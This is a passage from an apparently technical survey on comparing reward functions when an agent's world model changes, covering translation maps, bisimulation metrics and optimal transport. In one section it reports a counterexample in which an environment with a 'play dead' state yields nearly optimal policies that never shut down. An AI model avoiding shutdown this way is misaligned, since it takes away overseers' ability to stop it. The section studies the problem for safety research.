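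They also derived a rule for stopping optimisation in time, for someone who knows only that the true reward function lies within some angle θ of the proxy. Suppose an agent chooses A, B and C with equal probability, and the proxy is (3, −1, −2). The agent improves its proxy return fastest by moving probability from B and C to A, until C reaches zero and the policy is (5/6, 1/6, 0). Over this stretch, the return rises by 3.74 (the length of the proxy vector) per unit of distance the policy moves. After that, the agent can raise the return only by moving probability from B to A, and the rate falls to 2.83, 76 per cent of the earlier rate.

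Under the rule, the agent stops when the rate falls below sin θ times the proxy's length. Since 0.76 is the sine of 49 degrees, it should go on to A if θ is less than 49 degrees and stop at (5/6, 1/6, 0) if θ is greater. The threshold is 49 degrees because the nearest reward function that ties A and B is that far from the proxy. If the true reward function could be further away, it might favour B, and going on to A would then lower the true reward.

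If the proxy in this example is exactly right, stopping early loses the agent 13 per cent of the range. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss tended to be smaller when θ was small. Their upper bound on regret is also loose. For the three outcomes, it allows a loss of 45 per cent of the range even when the proxy is exactly right and the agent optimises it fully.

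The guarantee also fails if θ is too small. In the training-data example, a distance of 0.03 corresponds to an angle of 3.4 degrees, but the true angle between the reward functions, with equal weights, is 120 degrees. Someone who set θ from the training data would let the agent go all the way to C.

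## Carrying a reward function into a new state space

All the distances described so far compare two reward functions over the same states. An agent in an ontological crisis has an old reward function over one set of states and needs a new one over another. It can still canonicalise and normalise each reward function within its own model, but the last stage, subtracting one result from the other, fails. For example, the standardised form of (4, 0, −1) is (0.802, −0.267, −0.535), which has three entries, so it cannot be subtracted from a standardised reward in a new model with four outcomes.

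| What the comparison uses | Why both reward functions need the same states |
|---|---|
| subtraction | STARC metrics usually take the difference between two rewards for the same transition |
| potentials | shaping relates two reward functions through one potential, which covers one set of states |
| coverage | EPIC correlates the two rewards on each transition in a single sample |
| transitions | S′-redistribution keeps each action's average reward fixed under one transition function |
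| policies | regret compares the returns of the same policy under both reward functions |

The last row describes the most serious problem. A policy assigns actions to states, so no policy belongs to both models, and the worst-case regret that justified STARC metrics is therefore undefined.

Pooling the old and new states in one set leaves each reward function without values for the other model's states, and any numbers used to fill the gaps would be arbitrary. Comparing only the states that both models contain ignores the rest. Gleave and colleagues point out that a state has no effect on the EPIC distance if the chosen distributions give it no probability. This comparison is also impossible if the models share no states.

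A mild form of the problem can occur even when the states stay the same. Jenner and colleagues define a reward function only on the transitions an agent considers possible, since an impossible transition doesn't need a reward. If the agent then learns that it can move diagonally across a grid, its reward function is undefined for that move.

### A map from new states to old

The obvious repair is a translation map φ, which assigns an old state to each new one. The translated reward is then

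R^φ(s, a, s′) = R(φ(s), a, φ(s′))

provided the agent still has the same actions. The map has to run from new to old. A map in the other direction could leave some new states without a reward and give others several conflicting ones. After translation, EPIC or a STARC metric can compare the result with any other reward function in the new model. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theory of decision systems built from connected parts, follows the same rule, comparing values on different state spaces only after translating them to a common one.

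The map can also be random. The translated reward is then an average, so the agent's choice can depend on the probabilities in φ. Suppose the new model treats A and C as a single outcome, and φ sends that outcome to A with probability p and to C otherwise. Under the old rewards (4, 0, −1), the merged outcome is worth 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, so the agent prefers it to B if p is above 0.2 and prefers B if p is below that.

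De Blanc derives φ, the map between the two models' states, from the structure of the models. Both models have the same actions and observations. Each has a finite number of hidden states, a matrix Tˣ of transition probabilities for each action x, and a matrix O with the probability of each observation in each state. De Blanc wants φ not to depend on how the states are labelled. It should match the states one to one if the models have identical structure, and come close to doing so if their structures are nearly identical.

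The method uses a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse. With both maps, either model can simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one translates the new state into an old one, applies the action in the old model, and translates the result back. In matrix form, with the old model numbered 0, the new one numbered 1 and each product read from right to left, the method looks for maps that make four approximations as good as possible:

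| Prediction | What it should match |
|---|---|
| φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ | T₁ˣ, the effects of action x in the new model |
| φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ | T₀ˣ, the effects of action x in the old model |
| O₀φ | O₁, the observations in the new model |
| O₁φ⁻¹ | O₀, the observations in the old model |

The score for each mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the model's own distribution and Q is the prediction. It is zero for a perfect prediction and infinite if the prediction rules out something that can happen. The best pair of maps has the lowest total. (De Blanc's displayed formula has an extra map in each observation term, which gives the matrices incompatible shapes. The text of the paper describes the version above.)

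### The corridor with an extra square

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays in place if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

A simple hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and makes small improvements, found several local optima. The best result of ten runs gave this φ:

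| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end squares match the old end squares, and the new middle square is about equally likely to match either old middle square. In the other direction, φ⁻¹ sends old square 2 to new square 2 with probability 0.715 and to new square 3 with probability 0.270. To predict a move to the right from new square 1, the method translates to old square 1, moves to old square 2 and translates back, which gives the correct answer, new square 2, with probability 0.715. This adds log(1/0.715), or about 0.34, to the total score.

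The old utilities were (0, 0, 0, 1), so the translated ones are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. This example is easy because only one square in each model looks like the right end, so the observations practically determine the match. If the goal had been old square 2, the translated utilities would have been (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The agent would then value the middle square about half as much as its goal, only because the method couldn't determine which old square it matched.

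De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. The paper leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when the states are continuous.

### Every translation counts as no change

It might seem that the agent could now choose the translation that moves its value least. But to measure how far the value has moved, the agent has to express the old value in the new model, and it needs φ for that. The old value, expressed through φ, is the translated reward itself:

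d(R^φ, R^φ) = 0

This holds for every φ, however absurd, so we can't use the distance to rank translations. De Blanc concedes that, at a stretch, the agent in the corridor might stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than expected. Suppose the agent just picks its final square. The goals of standing at the right end and one step short of it are then (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Their correlation is −0.25 and their Pearson distance is 0.79, which is greater than the distance between two unrelated goals. Yet each counts as no change under the map that produces it. A goal of standing at the left end also counts as no change under a map that reverses the corridor.

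An agent could even map all five squares to the old right end, so that its translated goal would be satisfied wherever it stood. De Blanc's criterion rules this map out, because the old model would predict that the agent always sees the right end, and the divergence would be infinite. The criterion ignores the utility function, which protects against this kind of wishful translation but also means that a mismatch counts the same whether or not the agent cares about the states involved.

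An agent that already had a trusted map between the models wouldn't need a distance to choose a translation. Without one, it can test a translation with a round trip, translating its value into the new model with φ and back with φ⁻¹, then measuring the distance between the result and the original in the old model. De Blanc's maps return the right-end goal almost unchanged. The goal of standing in old square 2 comes back as (0, 0.851, 0.142, 0), a Pearson distance of 0.08 from the original. The map that sends every square to the right end returns total indifference, which is at distance 1 from any preference under a STARC metric with a single norm. But the round trip detects only lost information. If φ and φ⁻¹ are both reversed, every goal comes back exactly as it does under de Blanc's maps, but the agent goes to the wrong end of the corridor.

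Distances can also show whether a disagreement between maps matters. If two of the program's local optima translate a goal into reward functions at distance zero from each other, the agent can use either one. If the reward functions are 0.79 apart, the agent has a reason to keep looking for evidence about which map is right.

### What survives translation

Two reward functions that expressed the same value in the old model should still do so in the new one. Otherwise the agent's new value would depend on which of several equivalent versions its designers happened to write down. Positive scaling clearly survives, since translating cR gives c times the translated R. Potential shaping survives too. Translating the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) gives

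γΦ(φ(s′)) − Φ(φ(s))

which is again a shaping term, and its potential at each new state is the old potential of the state φ assigns to it. The calculation doesn't use the transition function, so it holds for any φ. If φ is random, average potentials take the place of single ones. Reward functions that EPIC treats as equivalent therefore stay equivalent.

S′-redistribution is less robust. Let D be the difference between two old reward functions that differ only in this way, so that the average of D over the next states of every action is zero. In the new model, the average for action a in state s is

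Σ D(φ(s), a, t) · P(φ(s′) = t), summed over the old states t

where s′ is the next state in the new model. This is certain to be zero if the probability that s′ translates to t equals the probability that the old model gave to reaching t from φ(s). In other words, translating a state and then taking an action has to give the same distribution as taking the action and then translating.

A map that has this property and also preserves rewards is an MDP homomorphism. Ravindran and Barto developed the idea for finite models in the early 2000s, to shrink large decision problems without losing relevant information. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) extends it to continuous states and actions. This version also lets the matching between actions depend on the state, which would cover some changes of motors.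 (Bisimulation metrics replace a related all-or-nothing test with a graded measure.) Translating a reward function through the map preserves rewards by construction, so only the condition on transitions remains to be checked.

If φ meets that condition, an agent can keep using its old policies by finding the old state that corresponds to its current one and acting as it would have there. Each policy keeps its expected return, and an optimal policy stays optimal even though the new model allows policies that treat two copies of an old state differently. All three rewritings also carry over, so reward functions at STARC distance zero in the old model remain at distance zero in the new one.

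Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give an example with a movable hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. A detailed model has 16 states and 5 actions, which make 80 state-action combinations. A person who doesn't care which way round the scene is needs only 11 combinations. Translating the person's reward function into the detailed model preserves every trajectory's return. The detailed model also allows reward functions the person could not express, such as 1 for pressing the button in one position and −1 for pressing it in the mirror image. Translation never produces these, so if the agent ought to care about a distinction its old model lacked, the reason has to come from something other than the translation.

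Lang and Forré have a general test for translating one set of features into another. For any trajectory, translating its description in the new features must give its description in the old ones. This requires both sets of features to describe the same trajectories, which is reasonable when the new model adds detail to the old one, but not when it implies that the old trajectories never happen.

### Translations that break the dynamics

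The condition on transitions has to hold in every state, not just on average. In the earlier example, an attempt at A ends in C one time in four. Suppose B is worth a guaranteed 2.3 points, and the agent learns that the start state is really two equally common states. The attempt fails one time in ten on dry ground and four times in ten on ice, so the overall failure rate is still one in four.

| Rewards for A and C | Attempt, old model | Attempt on dry ground | Attempt on ice |
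|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −1 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 and 2 | 2.75 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

In the old model, the two reward functions were equivalent, and both favoured the attempt. In the new model, the first favours B on ice, while the second still favours the attempt. One distance uses the range of achievable returns to measure both the size of each reward function and the difference between them. It rises from 0 to 0.67, out of a maximum of 2.

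In the corridor, no map can meet the condition. Moving left has no effect in new square 1, so that square must match old square 1. Three moves right from there lead to new square 4, which must therefore match old square 4. But moving right has no effect in new square 5, so that square must also match old square 4. One move left from it leads to new square 4, which would then have to match old square 3. Letting φ be random doesn't remove the contradiction.

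Translating rewards this way can badly distort the agent's behavior if the old reward function assigns arbitrary values to impossible moves. Suppose φ sends new squares 2 and 3 both to old square 2. Moving right from new square 2 to new square 3 then translates into moving right from old square 2 and staying there, which can't happen in the old model. The old reward for that transition could be 1,000 without affecting any policy in the old model. After translation, the agent would move back and forth between new squares 2 and 3 forever to collect it. Utilities attached to states, as in de Blanc's paper, avoid this problem because they don't assign separate values to moves.

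Most realistic translations will preserve the dynamics only approximately. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* proves that the value of a carried-over policy changes by at most

γR_max ε / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and ε is the largest mismatch in transition probabilities at any state, as a sum of absolute differences. At γ = 0.9 this comes to 90R_max ε. Two values can't differ by more than 20R_max anyway, so the bound is useful only if ε is below about 0.22. The icy ground already has a mismatch of 0.3.

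*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies the same construction to the problem of writing a reward function for a small set of abstract states and using it in a large environment. The paper bounds how much an agent loses under the original reward by optimising the translated one. The part of the bound due to transition errors grows with 1/(1 − γ)³. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 on the paper's measure allows a loss of up to 4.5 times the largest reward.

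### Values with no counterpart

Some old values refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. For example, an agent might care only about how many souls it saves, while its new model has no souls. If φ sends every new state to an old state in which the agent has saved nobody, the translated reward is zero everywhere. The agent is then indifferent to everything, yet by the calculation above its value hasn't changed. The EPIC distance between the translated reward and any reward, including itself, is undefined.

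A random φ can make an agent pursue an outcome by accident. Suppose φ gives one new outcome a 0.002 probability of being the old outcome "soul saved" and gives another a 0.001 probability. These small values could be left over from an imperfect search. De Blanc's φ⁻¹, for example, has an entry of 0.001 that matches an old middle square to the left end of the new corridor. An agent that optimises perfectly will still pursue the first outcome as single-mindedly as it used to save souls, and normalisation will make this accidental preference look as strong as any other.

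De Blanc suggests giving the agent a probability for each of many models and translating the utility function to all of them before switching the agent on. If the agent gives the model with souls a probability of 1 per cent, its expected return is 1 per cent of the return in that model plus a constant from the others. It therefore ranks policies exactly as it would if it were certain that souls exist. This is consistent, because the agent cares about nothing else and so loses nothing by acting on a remote chance, but its designers would probably still regard it as a failure.

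Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a way of writing goals that makes the failure visible. The utility function contains specifications, such as a description of a person called John Smith and of what it means for him to be healthy, rather than references to the states of a particular model. The agent looks for something that fits these specifications in whatever model it learns. If nothing fits, the agent either fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. Hibbard recognises that more than one thing may fit, and illustrates this with an environment of three variables, two of which the agent can observe. The goal refers to "the variable that isn't observed", which works only if there is exactly one.

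With this approach, the agent at least learns that its goal no longer refers to anything, whereas a translation map always returns an answer. But the matching procedure now has to do what φ did, and Hibbard assumes that a suitable procedure exists. Hibbard also expects matches to change as the agent learns. The specification would stay the same, so comparing specifications would again show no change, even if the agent had begun to look after a different John Smith.

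### When finer description moves the distance

Even a perfect translation can change the distance between two values. The earlier change from (1, 0, −1) to (1, −1, 0) had a Pearson distance of 0.50. Suppose the agent then learns to distinguish two versions of A, which are equally good under both reward functions. This changes neither value and gives the agent no new options that matter to it. But the rewards become (1, 1, 0, −1) and (1, 1, −1, 0), the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.64, and the distance falls to 0.43.

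Splitting an outcome can change which revision is smallest. For the rewards (1, 0, −1), swapping the bottom two is as large a change as swapping the top two, but splitting an outcome can make either swap the smaller change.

| Outcomes the agent distinguishes | Distance to (1, −1, 0) | Distance to (0, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| two versions of A | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| ten versions of A | 0.34 | 0.57 |
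| two versions of B | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| two versions of C | 0.54 | 0.43 |

An agent that makes the smallest acceptable revision would therefore swap B and C if it had a detailed vocabulary for A, and swap A and B if it had one for C.

This happens because the coverage distribution here gives every label the same weight, so splitting A increases its share of the total. The agent can correct this by dividing A's old weight between the two versions, a sixth each, and leaving B and C with a third each. The distance is then 0.50 again. The same correction works for EPIC in general when φ isn't random. If applying φ to the new distributions over states and transitions gives the old ones, each canonical reward in the new model equals that of the corresponding old transition, and the distance stays exactly the same. This is true even if φ doesn't preserve the dynamics. The correction fails if φ maps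 no new state to an old state that had weight, because no new distribution can then reproduce the old one.

The other solution is to use the metric from Skalse and colleagues' framework that measures both size and distance by the range of achievable returns. Dividing (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0) by their range of 2 gives (0.5, 0, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, 0). These differ by (0, 0.5, −0.5), which has a range of 1. Splitting A only repeats the first entry, so the range is still 1. The two revisions therefore stay tied however many versions of each outcome the agent distinguishes.

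This also works over many steps if φ is an exact homomorphism onto the old states and the start states correspond. The best return is then the same in the new model as in the old one. So is the worst, because minimising a reward is the same as maximising its negative. All the ranges in the calculation therefore stay the same, and so does the distance. Worst-case regret doesn't change either, because its formula contains only ranges.

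If φ isn't a homomorphism, the range can change, and often should. For the agent on dry or icy ground with rewards of 4 and −1, the gap between the best and worst policies grows from 0.45 to 0.75, because the agent can now match its choice to the ground. Ranges take more work to compute than correlations, because the agent has to find the best and worst policies in the new model for each normalised reward function and for the difference between them.

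## Distances defined across different state spaces

A comparison made through a translation map can be no more accurate than the map. Another group of distances needs no map in advance, because they compare a state in one model directly with a state in another, using the rewards an agent can collect from each and the states it can reach next. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) surveys these and other measures of how similar two decision processes are. Most of them are used in transfer learning, to judge whether something learned in one task will help in another. Measuring how far an agent's goal has moved after it replaces its model is a different problem.

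### Bisimulation metrics

Bisimulation is an exact test of whether two states of one decision process are interchangeable. Two states pass if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of interchangeable states. Because the test is exact, two states fail if one leads to a small prize with probability 0.50 and the other with probability 0.51, even though the difference would hardly matter to an agent. Such small differences may also be errors, since the probabilities in a model are usually estimates.

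Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the test with a graded distance between states:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [c_R |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T W(τ(s, a), τ(t, a); d)]

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second, W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total distance that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other, where moving a unit of it from state u to state v counts as d(u, v). The definition is circular because W depends on d, so a program solves it by setting every distance to zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the distances stop changing. The natural weights are c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ.

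The distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. It also limits how much the best achievable returns V* from the two states can differ:

c_R |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

Ferns and colleagues wanted to shrink large problems by merging similar states. On a grid of 25 squares, they compared this metric with one that ignores how similar the next states are. The second metric was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute in their tests, but at high discount factors it went abruptly from merging no squares to merging all of them.

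### Matching the states of two processes

Other researchers later applied the formula to pairs of processes, mostly without proving that the result behaves like a distance. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, supplied the proofs, for processes that may differ in both states and actions. For action a in state s of the first process and action a′ in state s′ of the second, they define

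δ((s, a), (s′, a′)) = |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a′)| + γW(τ₁(s, a), τ₂(s′, a′); d)

Each action is then paired with its closest counterpart in the other process, and d(s, s′) is the largest difference within any of these pairs. The paper's formula swaps a maximum and a minimum in one half of this rule, so as printed it would give a state with two different actions a positive distance from itself. The conference version, *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), required both processes to have the same actions and compared each action only with the same action in the other process.

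The earlier choice between a safe B and a risky attempt at A shows the difference. Here B is worth 2.3, and the attempt earns 4 if it leads to A or −1 if it leads to C. The attempt fails one time in four in the old model and four times in ten in the new one, so its value drops from 2.75 to 2.0. If each action keeps its name, the distance between the old and new start states is the gap between the two attempts, 0.75. If actions can match freely, the old attempt pairs with the new B, and the distance is 0.45, which equals the difference between the best returns in the two models, 2.75 and 2.3.

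Tao and colleagues prove that the metric is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality d(s, s′) ≤ d(s, s″) + d(s″, s′) for states s, s′ and s″ of three different processes. They also prove that |V₁*(s) − V₂*(s′)| never exceeds d(s, s′).

Their main application is a bound on regret. Suppose an agent in the new process looks up an old state f(s′) for its current state s′ and takes the best match for the action its old policy would have chosen there. Its regret in the new process is then at most

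[2 max d(f(s′), s′) + (1 + γ) × (the policy's regret in the old process)] / (1 − γ)

The bound is lowest when f maps each new state to the nearest old state, so the metric also produces a translation map. But the bound is loose. With named actions and γ = 0.9, the distance of 0.75 gives a bound of 15 points, while the agent that keeps making the attempt loses 0.3, the largest loss possible in the new model.

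### How well it predicts transfer

In one set of experiments, Tao and colleagues generated random processes with 20 states and 5 actions, found the best policy in one process and ran it in another. They did this 100 times at each of three discount factors γ. The regret never exceeded their bound, whereas an earlier measure failed to bound it. The new bound was also much tighter than the one in the conference version, especially at large γ. Twice the largest distance, without the division by 1 − γ, also bounded the regret in every trial, but nobody has proved that it always does.

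The other experiment used a real wireless network that served a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. The researchers built hundreds of simulators from its operating data, trained an agent in each, and then let each agent allocate the real network's resources. Regret, measured as lost throughput, rose roughly linearly with the distance between the simulator and the real network. A simpler metric, which compares only one step at a time, separated good simulators from bad ones less clearly.

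This is good evidence that the metric identifies simulators worth training in, but it doesn't show whether the metric can measure changes in value, because the goal stayed the same throughout and the simulators differed in how accurately they modelled the network.

Estimating the distance from samples may also take a lot of data. In a process with 20 states, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, the distances can't exceed 10. The paper's guarantee requires about six million samples of every state-action pair to keep the error below 1 with 95 per cent confidence.

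### The metric as a measure of value change

Suppose two worlds have a single state each, with a reward of 1 per step in one and 2 in the other. With γ = 0.9, the first pass of the calculation gives a distance of 1, the second gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, the third gives 2.71, and the distance converges to 10. Yet within each world all policies are equally good, so the two rewards don't differ in how they rank policies.

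The next table compares the rewards (2, 1, 0) for outcomes A, B and C with four replacements. In this world, the agent picks one outcome and stops.

| New rewards | Policy ordering | Distance, actions matched freely | Distance, actions keep their names |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0) | identical | 2 | 2 |
| (102, 101, 100) | identical | 100 | 100 |
| (2, 0, 1) | B and C swapped | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 2) | opposite | 0 | 2 |

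With free matching, a value is at distance zero from its exact opposite, because the action that leads to C can be matched with the action that leads to A. Likewise, in de Blanc's corridor, the goal of standing at the right end is at distance zero from the goal of standing at the left end, because the second corridor is a mirror image of the first. Keeping the names of the actions fixes this, but changing a value's unit still moves it as far as reversing it completely.

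The metric is sensitive to scaling and shaping, the two changes that Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to ignore, because it is never smaller than the difference in best returns. Doubling all rewards doubles the best return from every state, and shaping with a potential Φ lowers the best return from s by Φ(s), so the metric has to respond to both. This bound makes the metric useful for transfer but unsuitable, as it stands, for comparing values.

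The distance also adds differences in dynamics to differences in reward. With actions named, raising the attempt's failure rate from one in four to four in ten moved the start state by 0.75. Lowering the reward for A from 4 to 3 at the old failure rate would also make the attempt worth 2.0, and the distance would again be 0.75. The distance is therefore the same whether a belief about the failure rate was corrected or the value placed on A changed.

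This matters if an agent uses the metric to choose its new reward function. Suppose the agent accepts the higher failure rate and looks for the reward for A that leaves the new world closest to the old one. It would choose 5.25, because 0.6 × 5.25 − 0.4 = 2.75, which makes the distance zero. The agent would therefore raise the reward it assigns to A just to offset the higher failure rate.

The triangle inequality suggests a way to separate a change in belief from a change in value. One could define a third process with the new dynamics and the old value, then attribute its distance from the old process to belief and its distance from the new process to value. This works when both models have the same states. Otherwise, expressing the old value in the new model requires a map between their state spaces, which the metric was supposed to make unnecessary.

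### Choosing a common unit

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, encountered the scale problem while asking whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will also accept it in a similar one. They turn a metric with named actions into a distance between whole processes by pairing each state with its nearest counterpart in the other process and taking the largest distance between paired states. They prove that the result is a pseudometric.

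They also prove that if every nearly optimal policy in an environment shuts down within a certain expected number of steps, then every nearly optimal policy in a sufficiently close environment does so within at most one more step, provided no other state there closely resembles shutdown. Without that condition the result fails. Their counterexample adds a state in which the agent "plays dead", earning almost nothing and having a tiny chance of leaving at each step. The new environment can be arbitrarily close to the original, but its nearly optimal policies never shut down. A small distance between processes therefore doesn't guarantee similar behaviour in the long run.

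In an appendix, Gunter and colleagues observe that multiplying a reward function by a constant changes the distance but not the behaviour. As a possible repair for future work, they suggest weighting the two rewards before subtracting them:

|h R₁(s, a) − (1 − h) R₂(s′, a)|

where h, between 0 and 1, is the weight that brings the two processes closest together. For the worlds that pay 1 and 2, the best weight is two thirds, and the distance falls from 10 to 0 as it should.

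The method fails if the best weight is 0 or 1. This happens when one of the values is total indifference, because scaling the other down to zero makes the two match, which puts indifference at distance zero from every other value.

A worse problem appears even when the best weight is well inside the range. The repair makes the distance between rescaled copies of one value zero, but the distance to any other value still depends on the unit. For example, if an agent chooses once between two options and c_R = 1, the opposite values (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 0.5 apart, with h at one half. If the first value is written in a different unit, as (0.1, 0), the best weight becomes 10/11 and the distance to (0, 1) drops to 0.09. This also breaks the triangle inequality, because (1, 0) is at distance 0 from (0.1, 0), which is 0.09 from (0, 1), but (1, 0) is 0.5 from (0, 1). The repair also doesn't remove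 shaping.

### Standardising each value in its own world

A more thorough repair would canonicalise and normalise each reward function in its own world, as a STARC metric does, and then apply the bisimulation recursion to the results. Scaling, shaping and redistribution would then not change the distance. Symmetry and the triangle inequality would still hold, because they hold for any processes given to the recursion.

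This works in a single world if the actions keep their names and each state is compared with itself. The largest distance d(s, s) is then at least the largest gap between the two standardised rewards, and at most 1/(1 − γ) times that gap. The upper bound holds because leaving all the probability where it is gives an average distance no greater than the largest d(s, s). This largest distance is therefore within constant factors of the L∞ distance between standardised rewards, so it is itself a STARC metric and has the same guarantees on regret.

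Canonicalisation is the first difficulty when comparing two worlds. Value-Adjusted Levelling subtracts the return of a reference policy, and no policy belongs to both worlds. Choosing actions at random in each world gives more weight to outcomes that can be reached in more ways. With rewards of (4, 0, −1), the average is 1, and the standardised rewards, as shares of the range, are (0.6, −0.2, −0.4). If the new model has two equivalent ways of reaching A, the outcome with reward 4, the average rises to 1.75 and the standardised rewards become (0.45, 0.45, −0.35, −0.55). With free matching, the distance is 0.15, although nothing that matters to the agent has changed.

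Subtracting the best return instead of a reference policy's return avoids this, because the rewards become 0, −4 and −5 in both worlds before normalisation. Tao and colleagues' regret bound would then limit the loss from a transferred policy as a share of the range. But this canonicalisation isn't linear, so the STARC theorems don't cover it. Someone would have to prove a matching lower bound and show that a distance of zero means the two values agree.

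The second of these claims is false, even with named actions. Suppose a lamp turns red or green with equal probability, and the agent then presses a left or a right button. One value rewards left after red and right after green, and the other rewards the reverse. The recursion pairs red in one world with green in the other, where the rewards match, so it puts the two start states at distance zero. But an agent that can see the lamp would press opposite buttons under the two values, whichever colour it shows. The regret bound still holds, but only for an agent that also swaps the colours when it transfers its policy. Standardising the rewards doesn't help, because the calculation still leaves out the lamp's colour.

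### Comparing policies through the same sensors and motors

An agent that has changed its model usually still has the same sensors and motors. A policy can then be defined as a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations and past actions. Such a rule doesn't refer to the states of either model, so both models can predict its results, and policies can be ranked under either value.

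This removes the obstacle that no policy belongs to both models. The distance based on the range of achievable returns then works just as it does for two reward functions in one world. For the lamp, the distance is 2, the largest possible. The method needs no translation map and ignores scaling within each model. It also ignores shaping within each model, provided the potential is the same at every possible start state or the start state doesn't depend on the policy. However, the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

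The ranking, however, depends on what the agent believes as well as what it wants. The higher failure rate alone drops the risky attempt from first place to second, behind B. With only two options, that reverses the ranking and puts the distance at its maximum, although the rewards for A, B and C are the same as before. Lowering the reward for A to 3 at the old failure rate produces the same new ranking, so no comparison of rankings can distinguish the change in belief from the change in reward. Such a comparison can also miss a change in reward. If an agent learned of the higher failure rate and raised its reward for A to 5.25, its ranking would stay the same.

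One might try to measure the change of belief separately. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, defines a pseudometric for partially observed decision processes, in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. The two processes must have the same actions and observations. Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions over sequences of T observations that a policy π produces in each. The distance is

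D = max over π of W(P₁, P₂)

where π ranges over a chosen family of policies with limited memory. It is zero exactly when no policy in the family would lead the two models to predict different observations. Rewards play no part in it.

Even when D is zero, a remaining difference in ranking need not come from the rewards, because two models can predict the same observations while assigning different probabilities to hidden states the agent cares about. Suppose the agent never finds out whether an attempt ended in A or in C. The old and new failure rates then predict the same observations, so D is zero, but the ranking still reverses.

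Nixon's results on reward have the same limit. Merging histories that no policy in the family can tell apart preserves expected return exactly if the goal depends only on observations and actions and the policies can also use a clock. For goals about hidden states, there is only an approximate bound. In Tiger, a standard test problem, an agent listens at two doors and loses 100 points if it opens the one with a tiger behind it. Nixon calls the bound vacuous for this problem because the penalty depends on the tiger's location, which the observations don't determine.

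A goal that depends only on observations and actions would solve the confounding problem. The agent could evaluate the old and new reward functions under the new model without translating either one, so any difference between them would be a difference in value. But such goals avoid an ontological crisis entirely, and de Blanc rejected them as mere proxies.

### Comparing shapes with optimal transport

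The Wasserstein distance comes from optimal transport, the general theory of how to move probability most efficiently. Its usual form needs a distance between any two points, so both distributions must lie in one space or in spaces that are already connected in some way. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) explains that the Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares two spaces without placing them in a common one. It uses only the distances inside each space, and looks for a matching in which points that are close together in one correspond to points that are close together in the other.

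*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021) uses it to compare an expert's behaviour with that of a learner that has different states and actions. Each side contributes the state-action pairs it visits, weighted by how often it visits them, and a distance between those pairs. Jiang, Tavakoli and Zhao (2022), in *Hitting time for Markov decision process*, object that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two actions. They replace it with T(x, y), based on the expected number of steps the agent takes to get from one state-action pair to another under a given policy. The distance between two processes is then

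min over μ of ½ √( Σ |T₁(x, y) − T₂(x′, y′)|² μ(x, x′) μ(y, y′) )

where μ(x, x′) is the share of probability that the matching assigns to the pair x and x′.

This formula does not include the reward function. If two agents follow the same policy in the same world, the distance between their processes is zero, even if they want opposite things. Even if each agent followed the policy that is best by its own value, the distance would reflect only those policies. State-action pairs that the policy never visits get no weight. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a car that drives straight along a road and never steers. The value assigned to what would happen if the car did steer has no effect on the distance.

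Matching by shape also brings back the mirror-image problem, because a corridor with the goal at the right end has the same internal distances as one with the goal at the left end.

No published optimal-transport comparison seems to treat reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by scaling or shaping. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) covers work up to April 2026 and lists the main roles of optimal transport in the field: supplying reward signals, keeping a policy close to an earlier one or to recorded behaviour, describing uncertainty about the dynamics, and measuring errors in a learned model. Comparing two goals is not among them. One version of the Gromov–Wasserstein distance applies to Markov processes whose states carry labels, and standardised rewards could serve as the labels. For the distance to distinguish red from green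 or left from right, the labels would also have to include what the agent observes and does.
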